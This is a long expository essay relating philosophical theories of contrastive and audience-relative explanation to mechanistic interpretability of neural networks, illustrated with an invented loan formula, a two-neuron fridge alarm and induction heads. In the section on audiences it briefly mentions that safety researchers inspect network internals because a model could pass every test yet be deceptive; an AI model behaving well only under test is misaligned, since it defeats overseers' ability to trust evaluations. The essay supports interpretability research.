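# Contrastive, selective and audience-relative explanation versus mechanistic description of neural networks

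## What people ask when they ask why, and what a mechanistic description says

Philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades what people want when they ask why something happened. They tend to treat an explanation as an answer to somebody's question, usually one that gives one or two causes. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies the internal parts of neural networks (the programs behind present-day AI systems) and tries to work out how those parts produce an output. Its researchers usually use "explanation" to mean a description of that machinery. How these two kinds of explanation relate matters to anyone who has to account for what an AI system did, or who wants such an account.

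A story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton is the standard illustration of how an answer can miss the point of a why-question. In the version the philosopher Alan Garfinkel told in 1981, a priest who hopes to reform Sutton visits him in prison and asks why he robs banks. "Well," Sutton replies, "that's where the money is." *Relevance relations for the concept of reproducibility*, which retells the story, explains that the priest wants to know why Sutton robs instead of leading an honest life, while Sutton answers why he robs banks instead of gas stations or grocery stores.

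Philosophers write such questions in the form "why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. The contrast class is the whole set of alternatives being considered. Sutton's answer is true but fails because he and his listener have different foils. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, open with the same story and point out that people rarely state the foil aloud, so whoever answers has to infer it.

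Sutton denied ever saying the line. A mailing-list post, *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, reproduces the passage from his 1976 memoir in which he credits "some enterprising reporter" with it. The post also gives an early press version in which the line makes much better sense. In that version, stolen jewels were getting hard to sell, so Sutton went back to banks because "that's where the money is". The foil is jewel theft, and the answer fits it. The memoir gives a different answer to the priest's question. Sutton robbed banks because he loved it, and felt more alive inside a bank than at any other time.

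### Four findings about everyday explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that builds explanations of what AI systems do. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suspected that its researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop and found that 11 of 17 papers cited no experimental research on how people explain things, though they acknowledge that one reading list is a thin sample. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the neglected research and took four main findings from more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Almost all of this literature concerns people explaining things to other people. It also concerns what Miller calls everyday explanation, which covers why a particular thing happened rather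 than general scientific laws.

Explanations, according to the survey, are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the other thing out. Take the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works well if the foil is that she leaves the door closed. It does not work if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been just as good a reason for that. Nor does it help someone who wonders why Elizabeth opened the door and Michael didn't. Nothing in the wording of the question settles which of these the asker means. (Whether every why-question has a foil, and what exactly an answer must cite, are matters for the formal theories of contrast.)

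Explanations are also selective. Any event has many causes, and people neither give nor expect the full list. They pick one or two, which is called causal selection. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Most people find "because of faulty seals" a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both. Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people prefer the abnormal condition, which here is the faulty seals, since oxygen is present at every launch. People can leave out a lot when they select causes. Hilton charted the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

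Causes matter more to people than probabilities do. Miller illustrates this with a hypothetical student who asks a teacher why she got only 50% on an exam. "Most students scored around 50%" may be true, and it makes her mark unsurprising, but it will not satisfy her. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason why she in particular got 50% would be better still. The survey's label for this finding, "probabilities probably don't matter", is too broad. People do care whether an explanation is true or likely, but they are dissatisfied when a statistical pattern is offered in place of a cause.

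Finally, explanations are social. People shape them around what the listener already knows. In a study by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Each then explained the assault to a researcher posing as another participant. Some believed that this listener already knew about George himself, some that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight, and some that the listener knew neither. Participants explained the same assault differently depending on what they believed the listener knew, choosing abnormal causes that they thought would be new to the listener.

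Miller quotes a passage from the philosopher N. R. Hanson that shows how much explanations of the same event can differ and still all be correct. When someone dies in a road accident, a physician might give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning.

### What a mechanistic description contains

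A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Developers use a training process to adjust these values rather than choosing them by hand. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the model learned by examining the inside of the network. The result is a mechanistic description, an account of which internal parts do what and how they together produce an output.

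Most of the networks in question are transformers, a design that dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. After the last layer, the network converts the final activation into a score for every token that could come next.

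Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, an early transformer, which found that different heads specialised in different grammatical relations. Some linked verbs to their direct objects, for example, and others linked nouns to their determiners ("the", "a"), with over 75% accuracy on such relations. Each layer also contains simpler units called neurons, collectively known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which process each position separately.

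Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, so anyone who reads the code can list them. Researchers hope to discover features and circuits. A feature is a property that people can recognise and that the activations encode, such as "this noun is plural" or "this sentence is a question". It may sit in a single neuron or spread across many. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and their connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a network in the usual way, as a graph. The nodes are heads, MLPs, neurons or features, the edges are the flow of activations between them, and a circuit is a small piece of the graph.

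The best-known circuit needs only two attention heads, one in an early layer and one in a later one. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie", and the name "Marie" comes up again a page later. The early head has added to each token's activation some information about the token just before it, so the activation at "Curie" includes information about "Marie". At the second "Marie", the later head, which researchers call an induction head, uses that information to find "Curie" and copies it forward, which raises the score of "Curie" as the next token. The same two steps will complete almost any repeated pair, including one that never occurred in the training data.

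Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a component contributes to a behaviour. They run the network on one input, replace the component's activation with the matching activation from a run on a different input, and measure how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the component matters for whatever differs between the two inputs, so the result depends heavily on the choice of the second input.

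*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into steps that would apply equally to an engine. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The mechanism they find can be very different from how a person would do the same task. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, in effect turning numbers into angles and combining the angles, which researchers worked out only in retrospect.

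Sharkey and colleagues trace two lines of interpretability research to different questions. As neural networks grew larger, researchers in one line asked, "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and developed methods for finding the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Researchers in the mechanistic line asked how the model solved a general class of problems. The induction circuit is an answer to the second question. It applies to every repeated pair, including "Marie Curie", and researchers did not need to ask about that pair to find it.

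### Five audiences and their questions

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classifies the people who need explanations by what they know and what they want to do. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model knows a lot about medicine and little about models, an engineer typically knows a lot about models and little about medicine, and the patient may know little about either. The classification is based on earlier literature and reasoning about design, not on interviews with the people concerned. It puts auditors and compliance officers in a single group, but for mechanistic descriptions it helps to separate those who write and enforce the rules from those who look for faults, which makes five audiences.

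End users are people who use an AI system or rely on its output. A doctor whose software flags early signs of a disease in one patient might ask why it flagged this patient and not the last one, who had the same symptoms.

Decision subjects are the people a system helps to make decisions about. The usual example is a loan applicant who asks, "Why did you turn me down instead of lending me the money?" A general answer may not be enough. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2023 that a lender who refuses credit based on spending data must identify the specific behaviours behind the refusal.

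Regulators ask about whole systems more than about single outputs. A typical question is "What is the general logic of this system?" The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), uses similar wording when it requires providers of high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" in their technical documentation.

Auditors, whether inside or outside the company that built a model, investigate it for faults or hidden behaviour. They might ask, "Did the developers train this model on toxic comments?" *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) turns this question into a formal task. The researchers trained two transformers, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The task is to say which kind of data a model was trained on, given an input and an explanation that lists the model's one to five most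 important features.

Safety researchers want to know whether AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They typically ask whether a model will still behave well in a situation that nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues explain that this group in particular looks inside the network because a model could behave well in every test and still be deceptive.

These questions differ in type. The doctor's and the loan applicant's clearly imply a foil, much like the priest's. The regulator's and the auditor's are not why-questions as worded, and the safety researcher is asking for a prediction. Dhar and colleagues judge that mechanistic work is still aimed largely at developers, the only group for whom they list circuit tracing as a good fit. For users and decision subjects, they recommend methods such as counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have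 changed the outcome.

Miller distinguishes finding the causes of a decision, which he calls causal attribution, from explaining it. Extracting a chain of causes and showing it to a person is attribution. The person may be able to build an explanation from it, but Miller thinks it unreasonable to expect this of a layperson for most AI models, however well the causes are presented. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A specialist might meet that standard with a circuit diagram that means nothing to a loan applicant. If a description of a network's mechanism is true in every detail, is it already an explanation, and if so, for whom?

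## Theory of contrast: why this rather than that

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Even a description that is true in every detail therefore explains nothing until somebody has a question that it answers. He compares this with being a daughter. Every daughter is a woman, but she is a daughter because of her relation to her parents. Likewise, an explanation contains only descriptive information, and it is an explanation because of its relation to a question.

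Van Fraassen analyses a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its foils. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing may count as a reason. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it is committed to four claims: P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears R to P and X.

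The relevance relation is the least familiar of the three. Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor has warped. She may want to know what led up to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. If she already knows that, she may want to know the standing conditions that allowed it, such as a strong magnetic field. Or she may think the warping has some function in the station and want to know what it is. She needs a different answer in each case, even though the topic and the contrast class can be the same (the conductor warped rather than keeping its shape).

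### One formula and three questions

An invented lender makes the theory easier to test. The lender gives each applicant a score:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in the job

Income and debt are in thousands. The lender refuses applicants who score below 40, sends those who score from 40 to 49 to a human, and approves those who score 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one year in her job. She scores 60 − 30 + 4 = 34, so the lender refuses her. Suppose she can see the whole formula, so no part of the mechanism is secret.

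She can still ask several questions about the refusal. In "Why didn't you approve me?" the foil is approval, which she missed by 16 points. In "Why didn't you send me to a human?" the foil is human review, which she missed by only 6. She might also ask, "Why me and not my neighbour?" Like her, the neighbour earns 30 and has been in his job for a year, but he owes only 4, so he scores 60 − 12 + 4 = 52 and gets his loan.

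The table gives the differences that would each be enough on their own to answer her, in whole thousands and whole years.

| Her question | Points short | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why didn't you approve me? | 16 | 30 instead of 38 | 10 instead of 4 | 1 instead of 5 |
| Why didn't you send me to a human? | 6 | 30 instead of 33 | 10 instead of 8 | 1 instead of 3 |
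| Why me and not my neighbour? | 18 fewer than him | same as his | 10 instead of 4 | same as his |

The formula is the same in all three rows, but "Because you have been in your job for one year instead of three" is a good answer only to the question about human review. It does not explain why the lender didn't approve her, because with three years she would have scored 42 and gone to a human. Nor does it explain why her result differs from the neighbour's, since he has also been in his job for only a year.

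Her relevance relation could also vary. If she wants to know why the lender subtracts debt at all, none of these numbers will help her. She needs a different kind of reason, perhaps that people with large debts more often fail to repay.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic while making it less likely. In one of his examples, ten outcomes, including the topic, each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and that of each other outcome to about 0.00001, so the topic is now far more likely than the others.

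His example of comparing answers is close to the loan case. A university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, and it rejects a woman called Janet, who applied to the history department. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so "because she applied in history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman". He has no formula for combining these tests, and says he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest.

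### What the answer has to cite

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, and the foil shows that the asker wants the part that would not also have belonged to the foil's history. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but this does not explain the contrast, since he would have had the same reason for going to any of the others.

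The same test rules out some silly answers to the loan applicant. Her application was one cause of the refusal, but it would equally have been a cause of an approval, so it cannot explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton shows that this condition is too weak. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. It would therefore meet the condition, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The problem is worse when the question compares two people. Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis could not have given Jones paresis, so it also meets the condition, and we would have to accept it as the reason why Smith rather than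 Jones developed paresis.

Lewis's condition fails in this way for the applicant and her neighbour. Her income of 30 helped cause her refusal, but it could not have caused the lender to refuse him, because the lender would have considered his income instead. So by his condition, "because you earn 30" would explain why the lender refused her and not him, even though he also earns 30.

Lipton's Difference Condition says that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. He modelled it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. The applicant's debt of 10 meets the condition because the neighbour has no such debt, but her income does not, because his income is its counterpart.

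The condition is harder to apply when there is only one case, as Lipton admits. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which to look for a missing counterpart. The same difficulty arises with "Why didn't you approve me?", which contrasts one applicant's rejection with an approval that never happened.

He suggests asking how the past would have had to differ for the lender not to refuse her. That question is very vague, since she might have earned more, owed less, been in her job longer, or some mixture of these. A foil makes it less vague in two ways, which he calls focussing and fixing. When she asks why she was refused rather than approved, she focuses the question by setting human review aside. When she compares herself with the neighbour, she fixes everything the two of them have in common. Their income and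 years in the job are the same, so only the debt can explain the difference. She doesn't need to know beforehand what they have in common.

Real cases usually differ in several ways. Suppose the applicant has a cousin with an income of 25, a debt of 2 and two years in her job, who scores 50 − 6 + 8 = 52. Compared with the cousin, the applicant gains 10 points on income, loses 24 on debt and loses 4 on years. If the applicant had owed 2, she would have scored 58 and got the loan. A second year in her job would have raised her score only to 38. The debt seems to be the difference to cite, but Lipton leaves open how an explanation should treat several differences, particularly when they work against each other.

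Absences are also a problem because there are so many of them. The applicant did not get a pay rise last year, but she also did not win the lottery or have a rich uncle. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, argue that a small amendment to the Difference Condition accounts for why only a few absences belong in an explanation.

### A version for structural models

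Miller, whose survey found that everyday explanations are contrastive, has also expressed the idea mathematically. He uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how some variables depend on others. The loan formula is a small example. Income, debt and years are inputs, the score depends on them, and the decision depends on the score. To work out what would have happened in other circumstances, you set a variable to a new value and recompute everything that depends on it.

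Miller defines a contrastive answer as a pair of settings for the same variables. One setting helped to cause the fact, and the other goes with the foil. The two must differ, which builds Lipton's condition into the definition. The source of the second setting depends on the question, and Miller distinguishes two cases that are easily confused.

One type of contrastive question is "Why P rather than Q in this case?" An answer pairs the actual setting with one that would have helped to bring Q about, which is hypothetical because Q never happened. For example, an answer to "Why didn't you approve me?" could pair the applicant's debt of 10 with a debt of 4, or their income of 30 with an income of 38.

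The other form is "P here but Q there". Both things happened, in different situations, and the second value cited must have actually helped cause Q. In the comparison with the neighbour, that leaves the pair of debts, 10 and 4, as the explanation. An income of 38 can't be used because the neighbour doesn't have that income.

The distinction matters to the applicant because an answer to the first question can give her several ways to get the loan, while an answer to the second gives her only one way in which she differs from her neighbour. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Lipton treats a question about Smith and Jones as an indirect way of asking about Smith alone, with Jones standing in for a Smith who stayed well. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, thinks that comparisons between two people are very different from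 comparisons between two possible outcomes for one person, and leaves the former out of his argument.

Some contrasts have no explanation. If the lender also picked one refused applicant in ten by lot to send to a human, nobody could tell our applicant why someone else was picked rather than her. Lewis argues that when pure chance decides between two outcomes, the prior history would have been the same either way, so there is no difference to cite. He thinks we can still explain a chance event without a "rather than", because it has causes like any other event. Similarly, language models often choose the next word by a weighted draw. A researcher may be able to explain why one word got a higher score than another, but if the draw is really random, nobody can explain why it picked one rather than the other.

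### Can anything explain anything?

For van Fraassen, the "because" in "because A" means only that A is relevant to the question, and his formal definition puts no limit on what the relevance relation can be. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that this lets anything count as an explanation.

*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) gives the objection's central example. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the foils are that he died on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true statement about where the stars and planets were on that day then counts as an answer. By the same reasoning, if the lender chose "influence of the planets on loans" as its relevance relation, it could tell our applicant that it refused her because of the position of Mars.

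Van Fraassen's best-known story is meant to show that, in the right context, a tower's shadow can explain the tower's height. A guest complains that the shadow spoils his host's terrace, and the host explains the shadow's length by the tower's height. A maid later tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and that he built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover, every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. The usual reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is that the host's desire for such a shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. That reply seems right insofar as the question is about causes, since the guest has learned of a new cause but the tower still causes the shadow.

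The defence against the astrology example is better. Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, point out that van Fraassen restricts relevance elsewhere in the same book. On his account, accepted science determines which factors are relevant at all, and context only chooses among them. Since astral influence is not part of accepted science, the right response to the Kennedy question is to reject it, as his critics wanted. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of context.

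Kitcher and Salmon had expected such a restriction and thought that it would conflict with van Fraassen's philosophy of science. He would have to accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies. Salmon hoped to find the missing objectivity in Railton's ideal explanatory text, which is the full account of an event. Actual explanations convey parts of this text. Lloyd and Anderson answer that the ideal text would make no difference in practice because nobody can consult it. People who want to know whether a factor is relevant have to rely on the best theories they have.

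This rescues van Fraassen's theory from absurdity, but the theory now relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from other statements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something, the theory gives them no guidance.

This hardly matters for the loan, because the formula determines what is relevant to the score and doesn't include Mars. A large neural network has no three-term formula that anyone can read, so researchers have to find out which internal parts made a difference. A clear foil helps them decide what difference to look for, but it cannot show that they have found it.

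### Does contrast add anything?

Other critics doubt that contrastive explanation is a distinct kind of explanation, and Gijsbers collects several attempts to reduce it to the ordinary kind. Dennis Temple holds that to explain "P rather than Q" is to explain P and also explain why Q did not happen. In 1987, David-Hillel Ruben proposed that it is to explain P and then explain how P "eclipsed" (roughly, prevented) Q. In 1990 he allowed other connections between P and Q besides prevention. On these accounts, most of a contrastive explanation is the same explanation of P that you would give without the "rather than".

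Prevention fits the question "Why didn't you approve me?", since the lender cannot both refuse and approve the same application. It fits poorly when the applicant compares herself with her neighbour, because the lender could have refused them both, and refusing her did nothing to protect him. Lipton uses the example of Smith and Jones to make the same objection to the general idea that a contrastive explanation shows how the fact ruled out the foil. Ruben's broader version may avoid this objection, depending on what the other connection between fact and foil is.

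Gijsbers also takes a more serious problem for these reductions from Lipton. One evening Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* when he could have seen *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. The contrast is therefore easier to explain than the plain fact, which would be impossible if explaining the contrast included explaining the fact. Gijsbers adds the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why he uses a knife rather than a fire, but it hardly explains why he stabs himself at all.

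Similarly, in the loan example, "You owe 10 and he owes 4" fully answers the question about the neighbour. It doesn't explain the refusal by itself, because someone with the same debt and time in the job but an income of 40 would score 54 and get the loan.

Gijsbers finds a reply for the sceptics in Christopher Hitchcock's work. To explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, you explain why he saw *Jumpers*, assuming he saw one or the other. That is easier than explaining the whole evening, and it doesn't require a special kind of explanation. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of fuller, non-contrastive explanations, and that once this is clear, the two sides have no substantial disagreement left.

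Ruben is right that contrast adds no new causes, and that anyone with the formula and the two applicants' files could work out every entry in the table. But contrast still helps us choose among causes that everyone already accepts, and this choice can be most of what the asker needs. Lipton imagines a car that is belching black smoke, whose owner receives a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. This may be little help, since many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might simply stop the engine. It would be much more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

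The loan applicant doesn't need that sort of help because her formula has only three inputs. Someone with a complete description of a neural network would be much more like the car owner.

### When the foil rests on a mistake

So far, everything the applicant assumed has been true. But suppose she asks, "Why me and not my sister?", although the lender also refused her sister. No fact about the applicant's income, debt or job can answer that question.

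In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that no other member of the contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant reason is true. A reply that denies any of these is a corrective answer. Here the foil, that the lender refused the sister, is true, so the right reply is "We refused your sister as well." If the applicant asks what about her address counted against her, the presupposition about reasons fails, and the lender should tell her that the formula does not use addresses.

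Lewis counts this sort of negative information as explanatory. In one of his examples, someone asks why a CIA man was there when "His Excellency" dropped dead. "Just coincidence" is a real answer because it rules out a plot. Lewis also imagines someone who thinks any good explanation of current events must reveal the doings of the CIA. If the CIA had nothing to do with an event, a good explainer tells this person so. Telling people what they hope to hear has no merit, and an explainer who leaves a listener's false belief about the causes in place has explained badly, even if everything the explainer said was true.

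Sometimes the answerer has made the mistake, not the asker. For van Fraassen, a question arises only against a body of accepted background knowledge, which must imply that the topic is true and the foils are false. He assumes that the people talking share this background, but an applicant and a lender may not. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me when I have been in my job for ten years?" The lender's file lists one year. If she is wrong, the lender should correct her. If the file is wrong, her score should have been 60 − 30 + 40 = 70, and the lender owes her a loan. If the lender cited only her debt, the answer would be true to the formula, but neither of them would discover the error.

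Even if the lender is right that the applicant's sister didn't get the money either, the applicant will probably still want to know why she herself didn't get it, and that is a good question. The lender has to work out whether this is what she meant all along, which is a matter for psychology, and then answer it.

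## Theory of completeness: whether one description can hold every explanation

The loan applicant needed a different answer each time she changed her question, but all the answers came from one formula and a few files. This suggests that researchers could describe a neural network completely, once, and anyone with a question about it, such as a doctor, a regulator or a safety researcher, could take the part they need. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether something like this could work even in principle.

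### The whole story

The best support for the plan comes from Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), which addresses a different problem. Railton thought that a full scientific explanation derives what happened from laws of nature, yet scientists constantly give and accept explanations that mention no laws. For example, "because that rock contains uranium" is surely an explanation of why a Geiger counter is clicking, but it leaves out radioactive decay, the workings of the counter and all the relevant physics.

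His solution was to imagine the complete text and to treat actual explanations as information about it. For an event with ordinary causes, the ideal explanatory text would describe every cause, every link between causes and every mechanism at every level of analysis, and derive all the laws involved. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. A statement explains the event to the extent that it would help someone who hasn't read the text answer questions about the text correctly. Explaining is therefore a matter of degree. The remark about uranium explains a little, and a good physics textbook explains much more.

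Railton does not expect anyone to write the text. He thinks scientists want to be able to produce any part of it, and they divide the work among themselves. A chemist may not care how the substances in the laboratory came into being, but a cosmologist does, and a geologist wants to know how they spread over the Earth's surface. Even scientists who could supply any amount of information would have "no need to flaunt it" and would give each questioner only what the situation required.

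Lloyd and Anderson's objection that nobody can consult the ideal text is a good one for most events, but it is weaker for a neural network. The developers have every number in the calculation and can rerun it whenever they like, so an ideal text should be usable here if it is usable anywhere. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the developers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will.

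### A network small enough to describe completely

Take an invented network with two neurons. A clinic keeps vaccines in a fridge with two thermometers, whose readings are *a* and *b*. The network compares the readings and sounds an alarm if they are too far apart:

first neuron = *a* − *b*, or 0 if that is negative

second neuron = *b* − *a*, or 0 if that is negative

the alarm rings if the two neurons add up to more than 2

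One morning the thermometers read 7 and 4 degrees. The first neuron outputs 3, the second outputs 0, and the alarm rings. A nurse asks why it rang today and not yesterday, when the fridge was warmer. Yesterday both thermometers read 9, so both neurons output 0. She assumed the alarm responds to warmth, so she needs to hear that it responds to disagreement between the thermometers. A technician who asks why the alarm rang instead of staying silent may need a different answer, for instance that it would have stayed silent if the first reading had been 6.

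The argument for a single account is that a complete description of the network already determines the answer to any question about the network of the form "why P rather than Q?" To answer such a question, you need to know what happened and what would have had to be different for Q to happen. The description determines both, because it fixes what the network would do with any pair of readings and what the network would do if somebody altered one of its parts. People have different foils and know different things, so they need different extracts from the same description.

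### Complete for which contrast?

"Complete" may not mean the same thing for every question, which is a worry for the argument. This issue has come up in a dispute about the new mechanists, philosophers who hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. Their opponents say this view implies that adding details about the mechanism always improves an explanation, which would be a problem for the view because scientists usually leave details out.

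*Compare and Contrast* (Kohár and Krickel 2020) describes the usual reply that only relevant details improve an explanation and that relevance depends on the phenomenon. Carl Craver and David Kaplan made this more exact by treating the phenomenon as a contrast. The relevant details are those that make a difference to whether P or Q occurs, and an explanation can be complete for that contrast however much else it omits. Craver also denies ever thinking that more details are always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out.

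Whether an explanation of the fridge alarm needs to mention the second neuron depends on the contrast. A complete answer to why the alarm rang this morning instead of staying silent can leave that neuron out, because its output was 0 and the alarm would have rung without it. But the neuron is essential to explaining why the alarm rings whichever thermometer reads higher, and not only when the first one does. Someone who had studied only this morning's alarm could have removed the second neuron, seen no change, and concluded that it did nothing.

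A description that is complete for one person's question may leave out something relevant to another's. A single account for everybody would have to be complete for every contrast that anybody might raise. That is easy for a network of two neurons, but for a large network, describing the parts that matter to one contrast falls far short of such an account.

Kohár and Krickel think that Craver and Kaplan's version needs repair because of what they call the Odd Ontology Problem, the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem and the Ontic Completeness Problem. The fridge can illustrate all three. The Odd Ontology Problem arises because the alarm's ringing is an event in the clinic, but "ringing rather than staying silent" is not a further event, and it would be odd to look for a mechanism that produces it. The Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem is that if every contrast did have its own mechanism,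 the fridge would contain a one-neuron mechanism for the first question above, a two-neuron mechanism for the engineer's, and more for every other question anyone thought of. The Ontic Completeness Problem is that it is hard to see how a real mechanism could be incomplete, since only a description of the fridge can leave something out.

Kohár's talk *mechanistic explanatory texts* repairs this by distinguishing a mechanism, a description of it and an explanatory text. On this account, the mechanism is a real process, and each broadly defined phenomenon has only one. Completeness applies to the mechanism description, which is a text about how that process works. An explanatory text answers a why-question, and contrasts matter only at this point. Writing one involves finding changes to the mechanism that would have turned what happened into one of the foils. For instance, halving the first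 neuron's output would have brought this morning's total down to 1.5 and kept the alarm silent.

This helps the plan, since it allows one description to support any number of answers, but the answers are now separate texts that someone has to write. Kohár and Krickel also respond to a "vertical" form of the complaint about details. The alarm's two neurons presumably run on a chip, and a faulty transistor could also have kept the alarm silent, so a mechanist needs a reason not to tell the nurse about transistors.

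### Facts in the world or acts of communication

If the description and the answers differ, philosophers disagree about which to call the explanation. On the ontic view, neither is, because an explanation is a set of facts in the world. Lloyd and Anderson attribute this view to Wesley Salmon, who saw the words people use as a necessary concession to how humans communicate. Michael Strevens compares a philosopher who discusses how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion to see the stars more clearly. On the ontic view, the network's wiring explains the alarm even if nobody asks about it, and the nurse's confusion is a training problem.

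On the pragmatic view, explaining is something people do for each other. Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions takes this view, as does the position Nyrup and Robinson call explanatory pragmatism. The most precise version is in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025). Strevens compares explanations to stars and communication to the atmosphere through which astronomers see them. The paper reverses his emphasis and suggests that paying more attention to communication would account for much of what philosophers say about explanation.

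In their model, the listener knows that something happened and assigns a probability to each of several possible stories about its causes. "Because X" is true only in the stories where X helped to cause the event, so a listener who believes this answer rules out the others. The answer is good to the extent that this change in belief helps the listener achieve their goals.

In their example, a thatched house near Bob's burns down during a drought. Bob's roof is also thatched, and he asks why the fire happened. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the thatch alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, both were needed, or either would have been enough. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in such fires and −1 if it does. In fact, the fire needed both the thatch and the drought.

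"Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But the first is more useful to him. Before he hears either answer, the expected value of keeping his roof is −1/2. "Because of the thatch" lowers it to −1, which gives him a strong reason to replace the roof. "Because of the drought" raises it to −1/3, making a dangerous roof look slightly better even though the answer is true.

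Railton would probably say that the answer about thatch is more useful to Bob without being more explanatory. He warns that not every virtue of an explanation is an explanatory virtue, since one explanation may be easier than another to apply, or to translate into modern Greek, without explaining any more. Either way, the ideal text of the fire does not settle which sentence Bob should hear, because that depends on his roof.

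Bob's case also counts against a compromise that Harding and colleagues attribute to the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, context determines the contrast class, but once that class is set, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is listening. Bob's question and foil are the same whichever answer he gets, yet one answer is much better for him.

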